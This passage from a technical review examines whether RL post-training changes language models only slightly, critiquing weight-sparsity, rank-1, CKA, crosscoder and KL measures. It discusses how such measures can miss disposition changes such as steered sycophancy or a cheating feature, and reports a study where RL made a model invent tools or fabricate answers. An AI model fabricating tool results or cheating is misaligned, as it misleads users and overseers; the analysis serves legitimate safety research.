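Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained two models from the same starting points, updating only the weights that had changed in the original run. The retrained models matched or beat the originals on every test reported. In one model, 94.0% of weights were within 10<sup>−5</sup> of their values in the original run, and in the other, 90.5% were. All weights were within 10<sup>−4</sup>, but this is a weak test. At a typical RL learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>, a weight takes about 100 steps in the same direction to move that far, so many weights would probably be within 10<sup>−4</sup>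 of their untrained values too.

The sparsity seems to come more from the training text than from RL itself. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train a model on its own correct responses, about 90% of its weights stayed the same. DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, left only about 7% unchanged when the responses were unlike the model's own. Sparsity was almost the same with a KL penalty (69.8%) as without one (68.8%).

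### What rounding hides

Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are 2<sup>−13</sup> (about 0.00012) apart, so the stored value of a weight there changes only if the weight moves by at least half that gap, about 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. If each training step moves the weight by 10<sup>−6</sup>, the stored value changes after about 60 steps in the same direction. For a weight near 0.0002, it changes after one step, because the gaps there are about a hundred times smaller.

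This assumes that the training software adds up the small steps in a more precise format, such as float32, and rounds only the result. If it keeps the weight in bfloat16, rounding erases each step before the next is added, and the weight near 0.02 never changes.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32 to test whether rounding explained the sparsity. The resulting models performed identically, but their updates were not sparse at all. Every training algorithm they tried also produced full-rank updates, so exact rank did not separate RL from SFT either.

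Two models that performed the same had very different sparsity because of the choice of number format, so sparsity can't be used as evidence that RL preserves a model's behavior.

Sparsity also depends on the threshold. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored bfloat16 value was identical, and found 53.8% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RL model trained on mathematics. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the 10<sup>−5</sup> threshold and reported 77.4% for the same model. For DeepCoder-1.5B, the figures were 45.5% and 70.3%. The fixed threshold misses many changes to small weights, such as a doubling from 0.000001 to 0.000002.

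### The three gates

Zhu and colleagues agree that bfloat16 exaggerates the sparsity, and they found that it largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that rounding only reveals a real bias in where RL changes a model. Their explanation has three parts, which they call gates:

1. **KL anchor.** Each RL step changes the model's outputs only a little, even without a KL penalty, because of clipping. A small change in outputs then limits the change in weights, provided that every direction in which the weights move has some effect on the outputs.
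2. **Model geometry.** Pretraining leaves each weight matrix with a few directions that have large singular values, called principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that the small steps tend to avoid these and follow directions where the outputs are less sensitive.
3. **Precision.** Rounding hides the smallest movements, so the bias looks like sparsity.

The gate about KL limits a single step, and thousands of steps can still add up to a large movement.

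Zhu and colleagues tested for a persistent bias by comparing five RL models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In the layer they examined, this overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along particular rows and columns.

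They then altered two layers of another model before training, rotating matrices or reordering parts of them without changing the model's outputs. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. The pattern therefore depends on the values that pretraining left in the weights, rather than on fixed positions in the architecture.

The evidence that RL avoids principal directions is harder to assess, because rounding alone could produce some of it. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from its largest singular values and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RL changed these less often than chance would predict, and it changed weights close to zero more often. But principal weights tend to be large, and large weights have to move farther before their stored values change. Rounding could also explain part of the overlap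 between runs, because the smallest weights are the easiest to change in every run.

Singular values also changed much less under RL than under SFT, including in a pair of models with matched mathematical performance. But RL's updates are usually much smaller than SFT's, and a small enough update will barely change the singular values whatever its direction, because none of them can change by more than the update's spectral norm.

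The best support for this bias comes from experiments that restricted which weights could train. Training only the principal half of the weights gave the slowest learning and the slowest drift from the base model's outputs. Training only the non-principal and low-magnitude weights, about 70% of the total, closely matched an ordinary run in both KL and accuracy. Comparing how far each weight moves in float32 would show how much of the bias remains without rounding. Until then, the claim that RL favors certain parts of a model seems well supported, and the claim that it avoids principal directions less so.

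### Longer runs and separate runs

The share of unchanged weights also falls as RL continues. Wu and colleagues tracked two models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, through training with PPO, an older RL algorithm. Sparsity fell gradually while accuracy went up and down. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' runs, sparsity declined similarly, then leveled off at around 80%. In Zhu and colleagues' list, two checkpoints from ProRL, the long-training project, have the lowest sparsity, at 38.4% and 36.3%, meaning that RL changed more than 60% of their stored weights. Sparsity after a short run is therefore a poor predictor of sparsity after a longer one.

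Separate runs can change many of the same weights but move them in unrelated directions. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of RL models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The models in each pair were trained from the same base, and their updates were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. If two perpendicular updates have the same length, the two RL models are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the base.

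This causes a practical problem for model merging, in which developers average the weights of several models to combine their abilities. When Wu and colleagues merged two RL models with standard methods, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell below the average of the two originals, whereas merging two SFT models raised it. Both RL models had learned to do mathematics, which matters more for the small-update argument because it shows that very different changes to the weights can produce similar abilities. The direction of an update therefore doesn't identify the behavior it causes.

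### Weights that affect the outputs

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve rounding. It uses Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to each weight. For weight i,

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

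This is the average squared rate at which the log probability of the model's own responses changes as the weight changes. It doesn't depend on the reward. In RL, the expected gradient for a weight is the average of this rate multiplied by how much better or worse than average each response scored. A standard inequality then gives

$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x)}\;\sqrt{F_i}$$

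where g is the gradient and r the reward. A pass-or-fail reward has a variance of at most 0.25, so the gradient can't exceed half the square root of the Fisher information. Weights with little effect on the model's own responses therefore get a weak push from RL, whatever the task.

Zhang and colleagues argue that Fisher information is small for most weights because changing a weight usually affects the likely next tokens in the same way. After "She drank a cup of", a change that makes liquids more probable raises the scores of both "tea" and "coffee" and barely affects the choice between them. Over 1,000 steps of RL, the average Fisher information per token fell from 16% to 4% of what it would have been if every token in the vocabulary had been equally likely.

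In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Training only the top 0.1% of weights by Fisher information achieved 85% of the improvement from training every weight, and training the top 5% achieved 99%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights produced much less improvement.

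The inequality applies to the expected gradient at one moment, not to the total movement over a run. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical recent size, so a weight with a tiny but steady gradient can move as far as one with a large gradient. Zhang and colleagues say their theory leaves out optimizer dynamics, and they cite earlier work in which the choice of optimizer strongly affected sparsity.

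Zhang and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with those of Zhu and colleagues, who argue that RL avoids the directions to which outputs are most sensitive. Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a substitute for sensitivity because measuring it directly would have taken too much computation. Zhang and colleagues estimated sensitivity for each weight and found that the most sensitive weights were the most useful to train. Principal weights may be a poor substitute for sensitive ones, or the sensitivity of individual weights may differ from that of combined directions. Comparing the principal weights with the most sensitive weights in the same model would help to settle this.

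### One direction can be enough

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested how much of an RL update a model needs. They reduced each matrix's update to rank 1 by keeping only the direction with the largest singular value, scaled it up to match the norm of the full update, and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy.

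That figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it can overstate how much of RL's gain the rank-1 model recovers. If a base model scored 60%, the RL model 80% and the rank-1 model 79%, the ratio would be almost 99%, but the rank-1 model would have recovered only 95% of the gain. A test on Kuhn poker, a simple card game, avoids most of this problem because the model started out losing almost every game. After 5% of its training, it won 3% of games against a Gemini model. The fully trained model won 65%, and the rank-1 version won 62%.

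The same procedure worked much less well for other kinds of training. The table includes two forms of distillation, and in the on-policy form, a stronger model evaluates responses written by the model in training. Relative accuracy is the rank-1 model's score on MATH-500 divided by the fully trained model's.

| Training method | Average update norm | Rank-1 part's share of the norm | Relative accuracy |
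|---|---|---|---|
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |

Mukherjee and colleagues' full-rank updates are compatible with this result, as the bottom row of the 4 × 4 example shows, but real RL updates are much less concentrated than that example. The rank-1 part had only about a fifth of the update's norm, or less than 4% of its squared norm, so Cai and colleagues had to make it about five times larger to match the full update. Accuracy was highest when they enlarged it to about 70% of the full norm. The experiment shows that strengthening one direction is enough to produce the reasoning gain, but the other directions could still have changed behavior that the tests didn't measure.

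The comparison with SFT is not entirely fair either. SFT's update norm was about 1,000 times larger than RL's, although the paper's text puts the gap at one or two orders of magnitude. The SFT run also used a learning rate ten times higher. Concentrating such a large update in one direction per matrix may break the model. Enlarging the rank-1 parts to several norms would show whether SFT needs more directions.

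The models' outputs help to explain why one direction is enough. When Cai and colleagues had the base model continue from the first 20 tokens of the rank-1 model's reasoning, about one sentence, it performed almost as well as the model with the full update. Many of the tokens that RL had changed were openings such as "Alright" and "Let" or turning points such as "But" and "Wait". This agrees with the experiments on Olmo, where supplying the word "Okay" improved performance as much as RL did. If the gain depends mainly on starting the response differently, the update doesn't have to teach the model much.

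The dominant direction also changed steadily during training, so Cai and colleagues could extrapolate it. For Qwen3-8B-Base, projecting the rest of the update from the first 40% of training raised the average score on six benchmarks from 46.3% to 53.3%, compared with 53.4% after full training.

### What low-rank training shows

LoRA makes an update low-rank from the start. It freezes the weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update:

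$$W_{\text{RL}} = W_{\text{base}} + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 LoRA update to it has only 8,192 trainable numbers. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Schulman that found even rank-1 LoRA could match ordinary RL.

This shows that training can find a low-rank update good enough to earn the reward. It doesn't show that ordinary RL makes a low-rank update, or that the two trained models behave alike in situations the reward didn't cover.

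Rank 1 is also less restrictive than it sounds, because developers usually add a separate LoRA update to each of many matrices. A model with 36 layers and seven adapted matrices in each would have 252 rank-1 updates. Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of direction matters as well. In their RL runs, PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the principal directions, was no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates.

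Low rank doesn't limit how much a model's behavior can change. The adapter's output is added to that of the frozen original weights at every step, so the model can behave differently even though those weights stay the same. Training just 13 parameters changed accuracy by many points, and researchers have used rank-1 adapters to cause broad misalignment.

### Why size is a poor guide to behavior

A large change to the weights may have no effect on behavior. For example, Zhu and colleagues rotated weight matrices before training. A random rotation typically changes a matrix by about 1.4 times its norm, far more than mid-training or RL changed Granite-3.3. The rotated model still gives every response exactly the same probability, because a matching rotation elsewhere cancels the effect.

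The connection between weights and outputs depends on the full Fisher matrix, which covers pairs of weights as well as individual ones. Zhu and colleagues prove that for a small update Δ,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F(\theta)\,\Delta$$

If an update has length d and points in a direction where the Fisher information is f, the KL is about ½fd². With f at 400, a length of 0.01 gives 0.02 nats. With f at 0.04, the same KL requires a length of 1, 100 times greater.

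In the two-token example, suppose one weight raises the score of token A relative to B, and another raises both scores equally. When both tokens have a probability of 0.5, the Fisher information is 0.25 for the first weight and zero for the second. Increasing the first weight by 0.2 raises A's probability to about 55% and gives a KL of 0.005 nats, as the formula predicts. Increasing the second by 10, an update 50 times as large, leaves both probabilities unchanged.

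The approximation gets worse as the change in outputs grows. Raising A's probability from 50% to 80% means moving the first weight by 1.39. The formula gives 0.240 nats for this change, but the true reverse KL is 0.193. The approximation is more reliable for a single training step than for a whole run.

The formula also shows that averages over billions of weights can mislead, because an update that is tiny in most directions can still change the outputs considerably if some of it lies where the Fisher information is high. In *RL's Razor*, even the Fisher-weighted update predicted lost capabilities much less well than KL did. Researchers could in principle use the Fisher matrix to estimate KL from a weight change, but the full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so it is usually easier to sample responses from the RL model and measure the KL directly.

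## Similarity of internal representations

Weights affect behavior only through what the network computes with them, so researchers also compare the two models' activations, the numbers that each layer produces for every token. The usual similarity scores are completely unaffected by some changes in activations, including one that can alter a model's persona, so a high score is weaker evidence for the small-update argument than it may seem.

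### Comparing activations on the same text

As in the token-by-token comparisons, researchers feed identical text to both models, but here they record the activations at each layer. They usually reduce each text to one vector per layer, either the average of its token vectors or the vector for the last token. With n texts and d numbers per vector, each layer gives an n × d table for each model, X for the base and Y for the RL model.

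Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how alike the two tables are. After subtracting from each column its average over the texts, the formula is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

In each model, the dot product of two texts' vectors gives a similarity for that pair. CKA is the cosine between the two models' lists of similarities for every pair of texts. It equals 1 when the two lists are the same up to an overall scale.

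A more direct measure, per-example cosine drift, compares the two models' vectors for the same text. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, defines it as

$$\mathrm{drift} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos\big(h_{\text{base}}(x),\, h_{\text{RL}}(x)\big)\big]$$

where h(x) is the activation vector for text x. A third option is to measure how far the average activation has moved.

These measures can disagree completely. Suppose a layer has only two activations per token, and the base model's vectors for four texts are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The table shows three changes that training might make.

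| Change | CKA | Cosine drift | Shift of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (3, 0) to every vector | 1 | 0.84 | 3 |
| Rotate every vector by 90° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Triple the first number in every vector | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |

Ignoring rotations of the representations is often an advantage, because a matching rotation elsewhere in the network can cancel their effect. Cosine drift counts rotations as change even when their effect is cancelled.

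### What CKA cannot detect

CKA's insensitivity to constant shifts is more worrying. If training only adds the same vector to every activation in a layer, each column's mean shifts by the corresponding entry of that vector, and centering removes the shift. The layer's CKA stays at exactly 1, however large the vector is.

Steering, a standard way to change a model's persona, adds a constant vector to one layer's activations at every token. The right vector can make the model more flattering or more cruel. If RL shifted a layer's activations in the same way, CKA would show no change at that layer. Later layers process the shifted activations nonlinearly, so their CKA might fall, but not necessarily by much.

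CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose activations vary ten times as much along one direction as along another, and training leaves the first unchanged but completely scrambles the second. CKA would then be 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. A score that close to 1 doesn't rule out a complete change in how the model represents a feature that accounts for little of the variation, such as whether the speaker is being honest.

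### RL after mid-training

Runwal and colleagues used CKA to compare the pretrained, mid-trained and RL versions of three 8-billion-parameter models. They took 200 texts each from Wikipedia, the web dataset C4 and the GSM8K word problems, and averaged the activations over each text's tokens. The table gives the lowest CKA at any layer between the mid-trained and RL models. The last column gives the lowest CKA they report between the pretrained and mid-trained models.

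| Model | Mid-trained vs. RL: Wikipedia | C4 | GSM8K | Pretrained vs. mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | about 0.63 (GSM8K) |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | about 0.71 (C4) |
| Nemotron-H | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9993 | about 0.41 (GSM8K) |

Mid-training changed Granite-3.3 most at the final layer, where CKA fell to about 0.63 on mathematics but only to 0.89 on Wikipedia and C4. It changed Nemotron-H most at layer 48 of 52, and CKA rose back to about 0.75 by the final layer. Comparing the pretrained model with the RL model gave nearly the same curves as comparing it with the mid-trained model, so by this measure almost all of the change came before RL.

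Runwal and colleagues repeated the calculation on random halves of the texts and got nearly the same result, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0001. The result is therefore reliable for these kinds of text, but none of them involved using tools, for example, where RL might change the model more.

CKA also barely reflected a large gain in ability. RL raised LLaMA-3.1's MATH500 score by more than 20 points, yet its CKA never fell below 0.9996. This is probably partly because the GSM8K inputs were problems without solutions, and the models may represent a problem in much the same way but solve it differently. Averaging over tokens would also dilute a change at the few positions that determine the response.

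Nabi's much smaller study found more movement. It compared the activations of Qwen3-0.6B and a public GRPO checkpoint at the last token of 400 prompts, half mathematics problems and half factual questions. Cosine drift reached 0.511 at the final layer, so the two models' vectors for the same prompt had an average cosine of about 0.49. This doesn't contradict the CKA results, since a rotation or a constant shift could produce that much drift with a CKA of 1. Nabi did not train the RL checkpoint, so some of the drift may come from other differences between the two models.

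### Shift along principal components

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) use a measure that can detect constant shifts along the directions in which activations vary most. At each layer, they find the top two such directions, called principal components, and record the activations' average position along each. They then average these positions over all layers and calculate the distance between the base model's result and the trained model's.

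Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems by GRPO and by SFT. The SFT responses came from a larger Qwen3 model, with its long written reasoning switched on for one SFT run and off for the other.

| Training | Shift on mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT, with long reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT, without long reasoning | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

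RL moved the activations least on every kind of task, but on non-reasoning tasks SFT with long reasoning moved them only slightly more. Yet the RL model averaged 53.2% on the non-reasoning tests and the SFT model averaged 21.1%, compared with 45.7% for the base. So in this case the size of the shift was a poor indicator of how the model's abilities changed.

The measure has other weaknesses. Because it averages positions over layers before calculating the distance, shifts of +10 in one layer and −10 in another cancel out. It also uses only two of the thousands of directions in each layer. The result is in the units of the model's activations, so a shift of 8.5 in one model can't be compared with a shift of 8.5 in another.

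Huan and colleagues also measured the change in outputs, where the gap between RL and SFT was much clearer. On MATH-500, the KL from the base was 0.084 for RL and 0.372 for SFT without long reasoning. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283.

They then looked up how the base model ranked each token that the trained model had written. A token that the base model ranked third and the trained model ranked first has a rank shift of 2. The average shift was 0.98 for RL and 10.6 for SFT without long reasoning. In one example, the models were asked to write a resignation email to a boss. In the RL model's response, 14 tokens had changed rank, compared with 158 for an SFT model, which had learned words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" from its teacher's reasoning. As in the earlier comparisons of RL with SFT, some of the gap may come from the source of the training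 text.

### Directions for named traits

Most of the measures so far summarize all of a layer's activations at once. Researchers who are worried about a particular trait can instead look for the direction that represents it. They prompt the model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, average the activations over each set of responses, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

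To measure how far RL has moved the model along this direction, they give both checkpoints the same text and calculate

$$s = \frac{(\bar{h}_{\text{RL}} - \bar{h}_{\text{base}})\cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

In the two-activation example, adding (3, 0) to every vector gives a shift of 3 along the direction (1, 0), although CKA is 1. Measuring shifts along trait directions can therefore detect changes that CKA does not, but only for traits that someone has thought to look for.

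The direction itself may also move during training. Nabi extracted a direction that separated mathematics problems from factual questions almost perfectly in Qwen3-0.6B. The direction extracted from the RL checkpoint worked just as well, but the average cosine between the two was only 0.453. A direction taken from the base model can therefore be a poor ruler for the RL model, and it is safer to extract one from each. (Vocabulary alone identified 96% of these prompts correctly, so the directions may have been tracking the choice of words more than any kind of reasoning.)

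*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studied where trait directions come from. The researchers extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. Another model scored the continuations, and they kept only those that were coherent and showed the intended trait.

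Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the humor direction developed much later than the evil direction. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity near zero, so the early and final directions do overlap, but the directions kept changing after they first appeared.

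Even so, adding the early directions to the activations of the fully post-trained model made it express the traits more strongly. Steering became less effective mainly after DPO, and the RLVR stage that followed weakened it only slightly more. The results mostly held in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that directions for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the post-trained model.

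This is good evidence for part of the persona selection model, the claim that a network learns to represent these traits in pretraining and that post-training reuses the representations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also conclude that "post-training only tunes its volume". But a model's disposition is how strongly it expresses a trait when nobody is steering it, so tuning the volume can change the disposition a great deal.

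Their measure of steering is also designed to leave out how strongly a model shows the trait without steering, since it subtracts that baseline score from the score with steering. If steering raises one model's score for evil from 5 to 45 out of 100 and another's from 40 to 80, the effect is 40 points in both. The same inherited direction works equally well in both models, even though the second is far more evil without steering.

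### Comparing learned features

Researchers can also search for differences without naming them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many features turn out to have a recognizable meaning, such as "this is a request for harmful instructions". A crosscoder extends this to two models. It gives each feature j one activation level, f<sub>j</sub>, and a separate direction in each model:

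$$h_{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h_{\text{RL}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{RL}}$$

A feature has a direction in the base model and another in the RL model. Dividing the length of the RL direction by the sum of both lengths indicates whether the feature is shared or specific to one model. A ratio of 0.5 suggests that the models share it, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is specific to the RL model.

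In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) applied this to Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, training each model on the same mathematics problems, once by RL and once by SFT. Most features had a ratio near 0.5 after either kind of training, but SFT produced many features with a ratio above 0.8, while RL produced very few. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

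Shi and colleagues also reported that RL's most distinctive features kept changing during training, while SFT's settled early. This finding is less convincing because they trained a new crosscoder for each checkpoint. They point out that separately trained crosscoders can learn entirely different features, so some of the change may come from the crosscoders.

To find out what RL's gains depended on, researchers took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model across five sets of questions. They found 50 such features in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the larger one. Switching these features off made the smaller RL model fail over 40% of the selected questions in two of the five sets. Amplifying them in the larger base model let it correctly answer 56% of the selected questions on one science test.

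These effects probably overstate how much the features matter, because any disturbance that changes a model's answers can only help on questions it had got wrong and only hurt on questions it had got right. For example, random guessing on a four-option test would fix about a quarter of the errors. Disturbing randomly chosen features by the same amount would show how much of the effect is specific to these features.

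Crosscoders can also make a feature look specific to one model when both models have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traced this to the L1 penalty that many crosscoders use to keep features sparse. The penalty grows with the length of each direction, so training may shrink a feature's base direction to zero when the feature is present but weak in the base model. Alternatively, the crosscoder may reconstruct the base model's version of the feature from other features.

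To check whether features labeled as new were really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues measured how well each feature's direction fitted the base model's activations. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, most of the 3,176 features that an L1 crosscoder had labeled as specific to the chat model failed this check. A crosscoder that keeps only the most active features, with no L1 penalty, largely avoided the problem. They saw similar effects in models trained with RL.

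Shi and colleagues used an L1-type penalty, so their counts of model-specific features are probably too high. The gap between SFT and RL is harder to dismiss because they used the same method for both, but its size is uncertain.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found the opposite error in many features, which the length ratio classed as shared although their directions in the two models were unrelated. Those models had different architectures, which may make the error more common, but it is easy to catch in any pair of models by checking the cosine between the feature's two directions.

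*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call tools, using a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. Strongly amplifying one of the RL model's reserved features raised the share of responses that named an available tool by 65 percentage points. This shows that the feature can trigger tool use, but not that RL works mainly through it.

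But when Shportko and colleagues merely replaced the models' activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the RL model's rate rose from 19% to an average of 50.1%, and the base model's rose from zero to 6.8%, even though the base model had received no training. A behavior that appears while a crosscoder is running may therefore come partly from the crosscoder.

Another method models only the difference between two networks. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained small add-ons to a base model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time, to reproduce what a reasoning model's MLPs do differently. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, only about 9% of the add-ons' features related to distinctive reasoning behavior, while about 48% looked like ordinary language features and 37% concerned technical subjects. About 2.5%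 accounted for hesitation words such as "wait", and removing those features shortened responses by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four tests. However, this model was trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's responses, so the breakdown may not hold for RL.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to activate in different situations. This is the most serious limitation for measuring changes in dispositions. If RL teaches a model to cheat when a task is hard, the only change may be in when an existing cheating feature activates.

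*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a method that could detect this. It applies a single sparse autoencoder to every checkpoint in an RL run, so the dictionary stays fixed and researchers can follow each feature's activity over time. The paper tracks features for reasoning. Tracking features for deception or cheating this way would test the small-update argument more directly than counting new features.

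## How the choice of prompts changes the measured distance

KL, entropy and the similarity of activations are all averages over a set of prompts. A single pair of models therefore has as many distances as there are sets of prompts to test it on. For reverse KL,

$$D(\mathcal{P}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{RL}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

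where 𝒫 describes how often each prompt x occurs. Changing 𝒫 changes D, even though both models stay the same.

Weight distances don't depend on the choice of prompts, but they don't show in which situations the model's behavior changed. The Fisher matrix, which relates a weight update to the resulting KL, is an average over prompts, so the same update can give a large KL on one set of prompts and almost none on another.

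In Huan and colleagues' results, the RL model's KL from its base was more than four times as large on mathematics problems as on instruction-following prompts. SFT without long reasoning moved the model about four times as far as RL on the mathematics problems and 15 times as far on the instruction-following prompts.

Few other studies measure KL between the same two models on several sets of prompts. Shah and colleagues measured it for Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, which the model had trained on, and college biology, which it had not. Their two main penalty methods ranked in the same order by forward KL on both sets. The choice of prompts may affect the ranking of training methods less than it affects the size of the distances, though two studies are weak evidence for that.

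### One prompt in 10,000

Suppose RL changes a model on only one prompt in 10,000, where the KL is 50 nats. The average KL across all prompts is 50/10,000, or 0.005 nats, but a typical response to that one prompt is about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> times more probable under the RL model than under the base.

A change of 0.005 nats on every prompt would give the same average but a much stronger guarantee. A behavior's probability could rise from one in a million in the base model to at most about 0.09% on any prompt. If the change is concentrated on the rare prompt, that probability could rise to 100% there, and a service that handles ten million requests a day would receive the prompt about 1,000 times a day.

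*TMS* (2026) proves that if a test scores each response between 0 and 1, the trained model's average score differs from the base model's by at most √(2·KL). With a KL of 0.005 nats, the limit is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The theorem assumes one fixed distribution of prompts and limits only the average change over it, so the score on a rare prompt could go from 0 to 1 while the average moves by a hundredth of a point.

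A random sample of 1,000 prompts also has a 90% chance of missing the rare one, in which case the measured KL is zero. If the sample includes it once, the measured average is 0.05 nats, ten times too high. A 95% chance of including it at least once requires about 30,000 prompts.

### Invented tools after training on mathematics

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found a large change in behavior that barely showed up on standard tests. Their base was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already a finished assistant. They tested whether RL made it more likely to invent tools. Their test is built on 296 tools, such as one that looks up a restaurant's address. In one version, the user asks for a tool by name, but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

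The correct response is to say that the right tool isn't available. DeepSeek-R1 judged a response a failure if it invented a tool, used the irrelevant one or made up an answer.

The researchers trained the model with GRPO on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that require tool calls. In the main run, the model had to reason in writing before acting. In a second run with the same data, reward function and settings, it called tools directly.

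| Model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on SynTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Instruction-following scores fell only slightly in the main run, from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval and from 60.8 to 59.4 on ComplexBench, a harder test. On a separate test of ordinary tool calling, the score rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer who compared the two checkpoints only on instruction following would have missed the 55-point rise in the failure rate with no tool.

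The effect did not require training on tool tasks. When Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model on GSM8K, whose problems involve no tools, both failure rates rose during training as accuracy improved.

They conclude that the increase is more closely associated with the reasoning step than with RL itself. The two SynTool runs support this, but the run with reasoning also learned much more, gaining 0.23 in reward compared with 0.06. If failures rose in proportion to reward, that run's failures in the no-tool test would have risen by about 25 points, less than half the actual increase. So the amount of learning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but comparing checkpoints with equal reward would be fairer.

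Switching on Qwen3-8B's optional reasoning mode raised its failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when it had an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% when it had no tool. Both modes use the same weights, so a difference in settings can change the failure rate by about 20 points even when the weight distance is zero.

The system prompt may have inflated the rates in the irrelevant-tool test, because it told every model that it needed to call functions. The no-tool test avoids this problem, since its system prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant." Adding an explicit instruction not to use tools that hadn't been provided lowered the main RL model's failure rate with no tool only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training with DPO lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the reward on SynTool also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

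Yin and colleagues also compared the activations of the GSM8K-trained model with those of the original. CKA stayed above 0.9 at every layer on mathematics prompts but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on prompts from the tool test. By this measure, they would have missed most of the change if they had tested only on mathematics.

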